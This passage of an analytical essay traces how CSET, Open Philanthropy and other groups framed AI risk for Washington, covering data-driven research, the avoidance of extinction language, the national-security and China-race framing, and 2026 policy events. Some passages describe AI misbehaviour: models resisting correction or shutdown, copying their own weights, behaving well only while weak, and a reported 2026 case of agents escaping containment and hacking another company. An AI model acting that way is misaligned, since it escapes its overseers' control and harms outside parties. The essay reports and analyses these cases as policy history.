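The team also used language models to parse about 3,000 contracts for AI from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. *Harnessed Lightning* (October 2021), an earlier CSET study of how the Chinese military was adopting AI, had examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020.

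Purchases are better evidence than speeches, because military leaders can praise AI without buying it. Contracts also identify the Chinese military's suppliers, which officials need to know if they want to restrict them. But a university team can see only the contracts that China makes public. These probably leave out the most sensitive purchases, and reading eight times as many public notices doesn't reveal them. A language model can also misread a notice and repeat the mistake across thousands of others.

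Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner for ChinaTalk, pointed out that he could now code a data visualisation in two hours, which he used to assume would need a team and budget like CSET's. Toner replied that a larger team can still validate its results and test different models against each other, for instance to learn when a cheap one is good enough. I find this persuasive for the contracts but less so for simple charts, where CSET has probably lost its early advantage.

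### Did RAND and CSIS copy the model?

Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET had set out to show other think tanks a different way to work, and that it had been "really successful". She said that RAND now had a huge effort on emerging technology and national security, and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was doing more translations and data visualisations.

The claim about translations is easy to confirm, since CSIS runs a translation project called Interpret: China with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. CSIS publishes its selection criteria, including who wrote a document, how widely it is cited, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy. That makes CSIS more open about its choices than CSET is in its request form. CSIS's in-house design agency built the website, which fits Toner's remark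 about visualisation but doesn't show that CSIS produces more visualisation than before.

It is unclear whether CSIS got the idea from CSET. CSET was early, and its example may well have helped, but there would have been demand for translations without it. American intelligence agencies had been translating the foreign press since the Second World War, and Murphy had managed translations at the CIA before he did so at Georgetown. Several organisations also had a more immediate reason to start translating at the same time. In City Journal's *Parsing China*, Tanner Greer, who directs a third project, the Center for Strategic Translation, explained that most Chinese archives were closed to outsiders, officials no longer gave interviews and even visas were hard to get. People who used to learn about China by going there had to read more documents instead. Greer's centre also annotates its translations,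 and it planned seminars from 2023 to teach journalists, graduate students and government analysts to do such research themselves (Center for Strategic Translation).

It is harder to tell from the form of RAND's work whether it followed CSET's model. RAND had been producing quantitative security research for the US government since the 1940s, so it had little need to learn this from CSET. The more direct connection is Matheny, who ran CSET before he ran RAND. Toner also mentioned that RAND was researching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. RAND had gone beyond CSET's model here, since CSET had mostly left that subject alone.

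Translations can also mislead through the choice of documents, which better translators can't fix. *Interpret: China* promises a more "objective understanding" of the country. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study of 335 of its texts alongside the Chinese originals, finds that the slant comes more from which documents the project selects than from how the translators render the words. Something similar could be true of CSET. Each of its translations might be accurate, but the collection has so much on technology and the army that it could make China look more preoccupied with them than it is.

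### Speed, review and theory

The Washington forms have the greatest advantage over academic papers when officials have little time. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. By the end of November, CSET had published a tracker for the order, an analysis of its section on safe and secure AI, and another on its provisions for screening synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. No journal could have refereed a paper in that time. But the tracker lost most of its practical value in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Translations usually stay useful longer, because historians and analysts will still want to know what the Five-Year Plan said after it has expired.

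Faster publication meant weaker review, but Zwetsloot and colleagues did get feedback on the doctorates brief from five people, whom they thanked by name. One was Josh Trapani, who co-wrote the National Science Board reports that used the rival definition, so at least one reader knew exactly where the argument was open to attack. An anonymous referee with the power to reject the paper might have pressed harder, for example by asking for a headline based on the narrower count or a second projection with a shorter delay. But Zwetsloot and colleagues published enough of their data for readers to make the second projection themselves, which many refereed papers don't allow.

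Schneider raised a more basic doubt, that facts seemed to matter less than in 2019 and that shouting matches on social media had become central to the AI policy debate. Toner answered that, despite the headlines, the government employs many subject specialists who want details and respond to them. She had an interest in believing this, but it is plausible, because someone still has to write the rules and needs to know which companies and products they will cover.

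The loss of theory affected catastrophic risk more than most subjects. There is no dataset for Dafoe's questions about a world authority for AI, or about what might persuade great powers to give up control. A centre that prides itself on data will tend to pass over such questions, even if nobody there thinks they are unimportant. When CSET was six years old, Toner told ChinaTalk that there had been a giant gulf between the AI systems people could touch and test and the hypothetical dangers of future ones, but that it had shrunk in the previous two years. Researchers could now study current systems and extrapolate, which suited CSET's methods, and she was hiring someone to do it.

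## Why did they avoid the language of existential risk?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers who worried that AI might end humanity mostly left that worry out of what they wrote for officials. They expected to lose credibility by raising it, and some feared what a government might do if it took the idea seriously. But many of their colleagues in Washington never shared the worry, so the omission was only partly tactical.

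### Other words for the same dangers

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner 2021), a CSET brief, describes how AI systems could go badly wrong without anyone intending it. It doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". It sorts accidents into three types. In a failure of robustness, an unfamiliar or corrupted input makes a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people can't properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

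Most of their examples were invented scenarios with some basis in real incidents. Several correspond to dangers that Bostrom and Dafoe had described in more general terms:

| Danger in the earlier literature | Arnold and Toner's term | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| A machine skilfully pursues a slightly wrong goal | Specification | Software told to minimise unplanned outages on a packaging line destroys the machines that make the chips, so there is nothing to package |
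| A machine resists correction | Assurance | An autopilot counteracts its pilots, and the plane hits a hotel and kills hundreds |
| AI speeds up a crisis between great powers | Robustness | A missile-defence system mistakes glare for launches and fires interceptors, and China retaliates |
| Rival developers cut corners on safety | Competitive pressure | Boeing rushes the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and two planes crash |

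The autopilot example is the loosest match to the original danger. Arnold and Toner did write in one sentence that an AI system might actively resist control, perhaps through a strategy it had learned in training, which is close to the central fear of *Superintelligence*. But in their example, engineers gave the autopilot a feature that dampens sudden movements of the control wheel, and it hasn't learned to resist anyone. An official could accept the whole example without learning that some researchers expected capable machines to resist their makers by default. The missile example is much closer. It ends with Chinese commanders ordering a strike and leaves the reader to infer what might follow.

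Machine-learning researchers already used these terms. Arnold and Toner took the three categories from DeepMind's safety team and cited a 2016 paper on "accidents" by Dario Amodei and colleagues. CSET's introductory series on AI safety similarly defined the subject as finding the causes of unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems and making it less likely. Officials used similar words. In May 2019 CSET commented on a federal draft about standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI, and Congress's defence authorisation act for 2021 called for research into "trustworthy AI". A researcher worried about superintelligence and an official worried about faulty procurement could both endorse a sentence about robustness.

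The Center for a New American Security used similar terms. Danzig had written about "emergent effects" in his report for the centre, and its 2016 report on autonomous weapons, by Paul Scharre, had "operational risk" in the title. Open Philanthropy gave the centre a $24,350 planning grant to explore "possible projects related to AI governance", and classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

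Open Philanthropy also adjusted its wording to its readers. Its write-up of the first CSET grant, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication, discusses accidents and first strikes but not extinction. Yet Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, had previously been executive director of MIRI, according to the funder. He wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) for people who already knew about effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions), and warned that other readers might easily misunderstand him.

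A few months earlier he had summarised the same work for a general audience. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* described Open Philanthropy's CSET grant as a way to give governments better advice, especially on issues likely to affect how "transformative AI" turns out. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation had therefore stated its motive publicly, but in terms that few officials would have recognised.

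Toner fits this pattern less well. She made her 2019 remark about weekend reading on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists. She didn't say there that CSET's real purpose was to prevent extinction, although few audiences would have been more receptive to hearing it.

### Reasons for leaving extinction out

Anyone who raised human extinction risked looking unserious. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news article about effective altruists in the capital, contrasts them with regulators who usually deal with practical disputes, such as those over racial profiling or copyright. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told the publication that they stood out as "talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style". The article describes a later period, when more effective altruists were speaking openly. Officials in 2019, who had not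 yet used ChatGPT, were unlikely to have been more receptive.

Jack Clark of Anthropic later described such policy work as "eschatological", meaning about the end of the world. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making* summarizes his view that the work is hard because each group of experts thinks the other is wildly wrong, and because people get little feedback on whether their work is effective. A staffer who hears from two such groups cannot easily choose between them, and ignoring both is safer for their career than backing the wrong one.

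Some supporters also doubted that the long-term claims could guide policy yet. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, the foundation, which was the field's largest funder, acknowledged that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". It said the issues were speculative and beyond most organisations' planning horizons, and might be intractable until later or impossible to forecast even in broad outline. These doubts gave sincere believers a good reason to write about something else.

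Open Philanthropy's fear of premature regulation was also a reason to avoid the language of existential risk, since a government that believes a technology could kill everyone is likely to act quickly and heavily. Dafoe's concern about arms races was another reason. If AI could destroy humanity, it could also be immensely powerful, and a defence official might remember only the second part. But the fear of a race is a less convincing explanation of what researchers actually wrote, because reports on China's progress could alarm the same official just as much.

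The best argument for the milder language was that people could support many useful policies whether they thought human extinction likely or absurd. Arnold and Toner, for example, asked the government to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation. They also wanted money for standards and testing, and for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI research each year. Finally, they proposed working with other countries, possibly including China.

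The argument fails for more drastic policies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report addressed partly to the US national security community, calls for building the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and preparing for international agreements. The risk of blackouts and plane crashes can justify better testing, but not preparing to stop development of a major technology worldwide. Whether it was wise to avoid the language of existential risk therefore depends a great deal on which policies one thinks are necessary.

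### Did the staff believe it?

Many of CSET's staff probably didn't believe that AI posed an existential risk. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team at CSET was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming soon and will change everything. The staff of 2019 seem unlikely to have been more convinced, since the subject was far less respectable then and most of the founders came from intelligence, defence and law. Matheny may have been an exception, as Open Philanthropy considered him "unusually attentive" to risks from emerging technologies.

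Toner's position was also milder than her background might suggest. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board (with Helen Toner)* (2025), she discussed the scenario in which AI matches people within a few years, helps to build better AI and spirals out of control. She called it possible but "pretty extreme", and did not think it very likely. Someone who thinks the scenario improbable can still consider it one of the most important problems in the world, but has good reason to prefer policies that also do some good if it never happens.

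People worried about existential risk also seem to have had few private conversations with policymakers in which they could have raised it. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, someone who was helping the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, respond to a federal request for comment describes asking others in AI governance how policymakers saw the danger. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staffers. A few had, but not about AI risk. This was an informal survey of one person's contacts in the spring or summer of 2023, but it fits the other evidence that the people most worried about extinction were mostly not the ones meeting officials.

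The language of existential risk is probably missing from CSET's work more because of disbelief and a reliance on data than because of tactics. Tactics explain more at Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser knew the argument thoroughly and wrote separately for people who shared his assumptions and people who didn't.

### The charge of concealment

The harshest criticism came from people who shared the fear. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe objected to reasoning that runs roughly like this. Stopping progress towards AGI would be good but is infeasible, and people who demand it will seem extreme, so officials will listen less to their feasible proposals. On this view, it is better to be tactical about what one says, while never telling an outright lie.

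Leahy and Gabe answered that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention. They also thought the tactic was self-defeating, because if everyone who wants a halt asks only for what seems feasible, officials never learn how many experts want one, and a halt continues to seem infeasible.

A commenter replied that the essay assumed a communication norm that people needn't accept. The reply is fair, because a specialist who briefs a committee on visas isn't obliged to share their views on existential risk. The commenter still thought it would be useful for organisations to state both what they ideally wanted and what they were currently asking for. Few Washington groups had done so before 2023.

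Officials who read *AI Accidents* learned true and useful things, such as that nobody had a standard way to test a system for accident risk and that systems might resist control, though the illustration of this was tame. They did not learn that people close to CSET's main funder feared something far worse. By Leahy and Gabe's own test, that is a real omission but well short of a lie, especially if most of CSET's staff didn't share the fear. The charge is stronger against anyone who privately wanted AI development to stop but talked about self-driving cars when an official asked about the worst case. No one has shown how often that happened.

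In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), critics in AI ethics objected that Open Philanthropy's network talked about the apocalypse too much and that lawmakers didn't know who was paying for it. "It's all kind of hidden," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where congressional fellows came from.

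Politico found a change of wording that gave the critics some support. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology fellows in government offices, and Open Philanthropy had paid for its first group of fellows. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". A year later, that language was missing from Horizon's own web page about the fellowship. Horizon denied that it selected people for their beliefs about long-term risk, and Open Philanthropy had also promised ideological diversity in the 2022 document. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said many of its grantees in AI policy didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

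The foundation's published grants weaken the charge that it kept its aims secret, since anyone could look up the CSET grant and the reasons for it. But a busy senator's office doesn't search a foundation's database before asking a fellow for advice, so Skaggs's demand was still reasonable.

### What did the silence cost when ChatGPT arrived?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and officials suddenly wanted to know about AI. Toner told Clearer Thinking that the discussion of regulation in 2023 was the most serious she had seen, but that most of the momentum was gone by early 2025. This period was probably the best chance for people who feared extinction to persuade Congress.

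In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a reader asked why nobody in the community had spent the previous decade training advocates, building political contacts and preparing answers to common objections. One participant, who had chosen to work at an industry laboratory and advise decision-makers privately, admitted that the sudden change had surprised him. He had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. If he had foreseen the jump, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

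Others rejected the premise, pointing out that the field had been tiny and that a plan written in 2015 would have needed rewriting every couple of years. They added that most people had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and that there had been no sign this would change so abruptly. One commenter argued that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, citing sympathetic coverage in most major Western newspapers and millions of dollars from the British government for AI safety.

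Staying silent about extinction probably did little to weaken their case, because officials in 2020 had no system like ChatGPT to try for themselves. It hurt preparation more. Researchers could have worked out in private how a licensing system for advanced AI might operate, and which agency should run it, without mentioning extinction. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, the writer recalls only starting to think hard about those questions while working on the request for comment, months after ChatGPT came out.

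### The extinction statement of May 2023

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had prepared earlier than most. In the LessWrong debate he recalled concluding in 2022 that a surge of interest was coming, partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party were growing anxious about AI. He cut back his technical research and wrote for wider audiences. One paper argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. He had heard that this story polled much better than the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only while it is weak. He held the finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

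The caution about discussing existential risk ended on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for CSET's cautious briefs, had also given the center $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico.

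The May 2023 statement gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all four could easily sign it. Like the malicious-use report of 2018, it gave officials nothing specific to do, but it made the subject easier to raise. A researcher who mentioned extinction to a staffer in 2021 had to defend the idea personally. After the statement, the same researcher could point out that the heads of the companies building the technology had signed it.

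*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave more detail in June, dividing the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, accidents within organisations and rogue AIs. Policymakers in Washington already knew the first three from milder reports, and the paper listed them alongside rogue AIs under a title that used the word "catastrophic".

Think tanks followed in September, when CSET's Murdick and a RAND researcher testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI's long-term risks. By then Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI.

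Speaking more openly about existential risk also drew criticism. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature" of reality, and feared it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what the claims were based on, questions that no one could answer in a one-sentence statement. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. But Congress has limited time for technology, and Venkatasubramanian thought it might focus on the subject only once.

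AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* went further, arguing that companies promoted future dangers to distract from present ones, especially while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. It noted that official documents, such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021, hadn't listed societal collapse among AI's risks. Those omissions fit the earlier avoidance of the language, and self-interest may well explain why some executives signed. But self-interest can't explain where the idea came from, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were promoting it long before these companies had products to protect. If the companies were trying to stop the AI Act, they failed, since the EU passed it.

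Some of the old caution remained after 2023. Toner told Clearer Thinking in February 2025 that many members of Congress worried about deepfakes and privacy, while concern about a superintelligent system taking over was "more niche". In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares objected to "safe-seeming messaging" and claimed that plain speech was getting results with politicians that summer. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. AI systems improved enormously over the same period, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from franker language.

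CSET was still choosing its words carefully in 2025. When Toner told ChinaTalk that the centre would do more work on the most advanced systems, she preferred the term "frontier AI" because she found the concept of AGI "messy and contested".

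## What did the national-security framing do to the arguments?

The national-security framing presents AI risk as a matter of threats to the state, such as foreign rivals, weapons, espionage and military accidents. Officials with the power to act listened to researchers who used it. The framing also shifted blame from AI systems and their developers to thieves and foreign enemies, and the favoured remedies changed accordingly. Its central premise, that the United States must stay ahead of China, became a powerful argument against regulating American AI companies.

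### One danger, three security problems

Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that a developer could lose control of a powerful model, which would copy itself onto outside computers and resist shutdown because of its own goals, without any help from an enemy. A security official is more likely to recognise related problems, such as a spy stealing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and running a copy, a hostile state misusing a powerful model of its own, or an army fielding a system that malfunctions.

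| Version | Who is to blame | Remedies it favours | Remedies it tends to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model escapes | Its developer | Safety research, outside testing, powers to delay or stop development | Few, but it gives officials no enemy to act against |
| Theft of the weights | A spy or an insider | Guarded data centres, vetted staff, secrecy | Limits on what the rightful owner may train or release |
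| Misuse by a rival | A hostile state | Export controls, a larger American lead | Slowing down, and safety work with the rival |
| A military accident | The armed forces and their suppliers | Testing, resilient design, agreements for crises | Rules for models that no military uses |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a plan to protect AI models from theft. More than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip providers and national-security leaders, are working on a security standard that could withstand the most capable states. The institute wants to ensure that increasingly autonomous systems "cannot be manipulated or overtaken by bad actors and nation-state adversaries". In this wording, developers lose control of a model only when someone else takes it. The plan still overlaps with the original danger, because defences that stop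 a spy from copying the weights might also stop the model from copying them itself. But those defences wouldn't help if the owner chose to release the model.

An incident in the summer of 2026 fits none of the three security versions. The reporters Sanger and Volz report that OpenAI's agents escaped their confines and hacked into another company's library of AI tools. Nobody had stolen the agents, and no rival state or army was using them. A bigger lead over China would not have prevented the break-in, though better containment might have.

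Some proposals kept more of the original concern about catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* starts from warnings of global catastrophe and proposes a much larger federal testing centre with high-security computing. Other writers used the security framing to dismiss the concern. A 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs* assured readers that they needn't fear a robot uprising, because the real threat would come from humans.

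### What does calling something a security threat do?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how an issue becomes a security matter, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with standing declares a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or bypassing the legislature. The process also narrows who may speak, since security officials have information and authority that others lack. It can work whether or not the threat is real. The three scholars generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

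The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). When Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on a panel and called for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Such accusations make it politically risky to invite the people with whom the United States would have to cooperate. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a critique from AI ethics, argues that the arms-race story is deeply racialised, which earlier critics had barely discussed.

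In the United States, the threat from China served more often as a reason to exempt companies from ordinary rules than as a reason for the state to take new powers over a dangerous technology. This is another respect in which the theory fits less well, since it would lead one to expect new state powers.

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Danzig had used the security community's own terms to warn it about the race. *Technology Roulette* (2018), his report for the Center for a New American Security, accepts that the American military has strong reasons to seek superiority, including deterrence. But deterrence works on people who intend harm, so it can't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He thought that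 nobody could reliably estimate this risk, and that keeping humans "in the loop" would help little, and less over time.

Danzig wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents and design systems that could recover from failure. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents control their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties. CNAS (2018) lists senior members of the establishment he was criticising on the launch panel: a retired vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies. A security argument could therefore lead to cooperation with rivals, although the later race argument left out this part of his advice.

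In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. The risks they discussed included cutting corners on safety and governance, and conflict between states. They also looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, but the audience there had little influence over defence budgets.

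*Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018), a review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding of the investor Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, gave policy readers a similar warning. Lee thought China would soon match or overtake the United States, partly because it had so much data. The review replied that a dataset mostly helps with questions about that dataset, so knowing which news stories Chinese consumers like doesn't make an army stronger. It also noted that a Chinese semiconductor fund announced at $150 billion had invested only $12 billion in four years.

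They accepted some competition, and supported measures against illicit technology transfer and funding for basic research. But they feared that a Cold War mindset would push governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. They quoted Eric Schmidt, who had predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. In September 2025 Toner told Wiblin that China was about nine months behind. This is one informed person's estimate, but it suggests that the reviewers were right to doubt Schmidt.

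Toner had told the commission on China in 2019 not to treat AI as a "widget" to lock inside the country, and she explained to Wiblin and Harris how doing so could backfire. Under American export rules, letting a foreigner work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory can count as an export, because the foreigner learns about the technology. If the government applied such rules to AI, many of the best researchers would probably leave. Toner thought that what mattered was how countries used AI, and that asking who would get it first was as strange as asking who would get electricity first.

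She made an exception for a single trained model, which she suggested was more like a secret hacking technique, something states do seem able to keep to themselves. This exception became important once a few companies had models that most others couldn't match. Her advice is therefore compatible with guarding the weights of one model, but not with trying to keep the whole field inside the country.

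### Why use the framing anyway?

Security officials had authority, budgets and support in both parties. An official who buys systems for the Pentagon can refuse one that fails its tests, a power that philosophers in Oxford did not have. The accidents Danzig described were also part of catastrophic risk, and someone had to raise them with the people who would operate the systems.

Bipartisan support was rarer still. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that people in Washington could get anything done if they attached the word "China" to it. Toner, more worried, told Wiblin that because "China bad" was one of the few things people agreed on, they could support a policy that hurt China without settling what it was for or how to tell whether it was working. Researchers who used the framing gained allies who hadn't necessarily accepted their aims.

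Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), thought that talking about national security to conservatives and about restraining big technology companies to liberals had worked best in 2023, when politicians knew little about AI and admitted it. By 2025 many Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, and Leicht doubted that renaming it "AI security" would fool anyone who could look up what the same people had said two years earlier. He thought advocates would have to give up some of their old demands, because adding secure data centres and export controls to the list had not been enough.

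Authority is also less useful if officials lower their standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has weakened long-established safety engineering principles, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe for critical uses. If so, the Pentagon might accept the accidents in a race that Danzig hoped it would prevent.

### How did the race become an argument against regulation?

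Companies were using the argument before CSET existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer collected both examples.

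*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has connections to both sides of this dispute. It draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent of his 2018 warning. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's view of the race. The researchers lent some credibility to the idea of a contest with China, though companies would surely have used that idea without them.

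The premise that America must stay ahead can be used to argue for slowing China down, for example with chip controls, or against slowing American companies down. Anyone who wants only the limits on China needs a further argument. The best one is probably that a country comfortably ahead has time to test its models properly, though this works only if its government is willing to use that time.

In 2025 the federal government mostly drew the conclusion that favoured the companies. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, his adviser David Sacks said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". That July the White House published an action plan for winning the AI race that called for removing regulatory barriers. Some Democrats also supported the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May at which Ted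 Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The clearest test came on 21 May 2026, when Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have created a voluntary framework for companies to show the government advanced models before releasing them. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening.

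Trump cited the race with China as his reason for delaying the AI order, but commercial interests may have mattered as much. Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues noted in *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race* (2026) that industry advocates feared for profits if the order slowed releases or forced changes to models.

Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June. It let the government examine the national-security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* had put the period in the draft at 90 days. Sanger and Volz add that the review is voluntary and leaves out open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Defenders of the security framing can still count this as a modest success, because a president hostile to regulation accepted a review of security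 risks, even a weak one.

Trump was much less receptive to the original concern about catastrophic risk. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, a reporter asked Trump whether he worried about human extinction. He said he did not, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". A few days later, in Ireland, he dismissed calls for a slowdown from the heads of the leading laboratories. He said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The lead was supposed to allow time for safety work, but Trump treated it as a reason not to slow down.

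Not all Republicans agreed with Trump. The Indian Express reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a special session on AI. Cruz, who had talked of beating China a year earlier, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". But officials who wanted to do more were afraid of getting ahead of the president, a former cybersecurity official told Sanger and Volz.

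### Is there a race?

The answer depends on what counts as a race. Toner told Wiblin that she was happy to say the two countries were competing. But a race has a finish line, and coming second is worthless. AI might have a finish line if the first system able to improve itself pulled permanently ahead of the others. If AI instead spreads gradually through many uses, a country slightly behind loses much less, and cutting corners to stay ahead makes less sense.

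China's policies fit the gradual picture better. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. This is decent evidence about Beijing's priorities so far, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it came to believe that the winner takes everything.

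American talk of a race could help convince China that it has to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to once the idea of a race takes hold. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about in 2018.

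### The Frontier Security Institute

Safety groups still kept the security framing. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced a new Washington institute called the Frontier Security Institute. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the institute as a "translation layer" between the developers of frontier AI and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its first projects were to cover the security of advanced models, how military and intelligence users test and operate them, and how AI affects stability between states. These topics correspond closely to theft, military accidents and rivalry, and the announcement doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

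The founders of the Frontier Security Institute had backgrounds much like those of CSET's founders in 2019. Isaac Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years in the Navy, advised the Secretary of Defense on China and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, had been Acting Secretary of Commerce. In July the institute named 14 fellows, including two former CIA analysts and a designer of wargames, to help with studies on protecting AI "from theft and sabotage" and strengthening the government's position against adversaries. None of their published biographies mentions research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

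According to *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, an early version of the Frontier Security Institute's website, the institute planned to develop tests for the Pentagon with Scale AI, a company that supplies the military. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale knows a lot about testing models, but it also benefits when the Pentagon buys more AI. The institute's *For National Security Leaders* described AI adoption and American strategic advantage as "mutually reinforcing", whereas Danzig had told a similar audience that the pursuit of superiority would make accidents more likely.

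The plan closest to the Center for AI Safety's original concern was to collect findings from rival laboratories, remove the names and pass the results to the government. The institute argued that antitrust law discourages laboratories from sharing such findings with each other, and that they can't speak publicly about threats their systems reveal. A laboratory whose model had evaded its controls could use this channel to warn officials without identifying itself, but the officials would still have to act on a warning that involved no foreign enemy.

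## Did the research shape the controls on chip exports to China?

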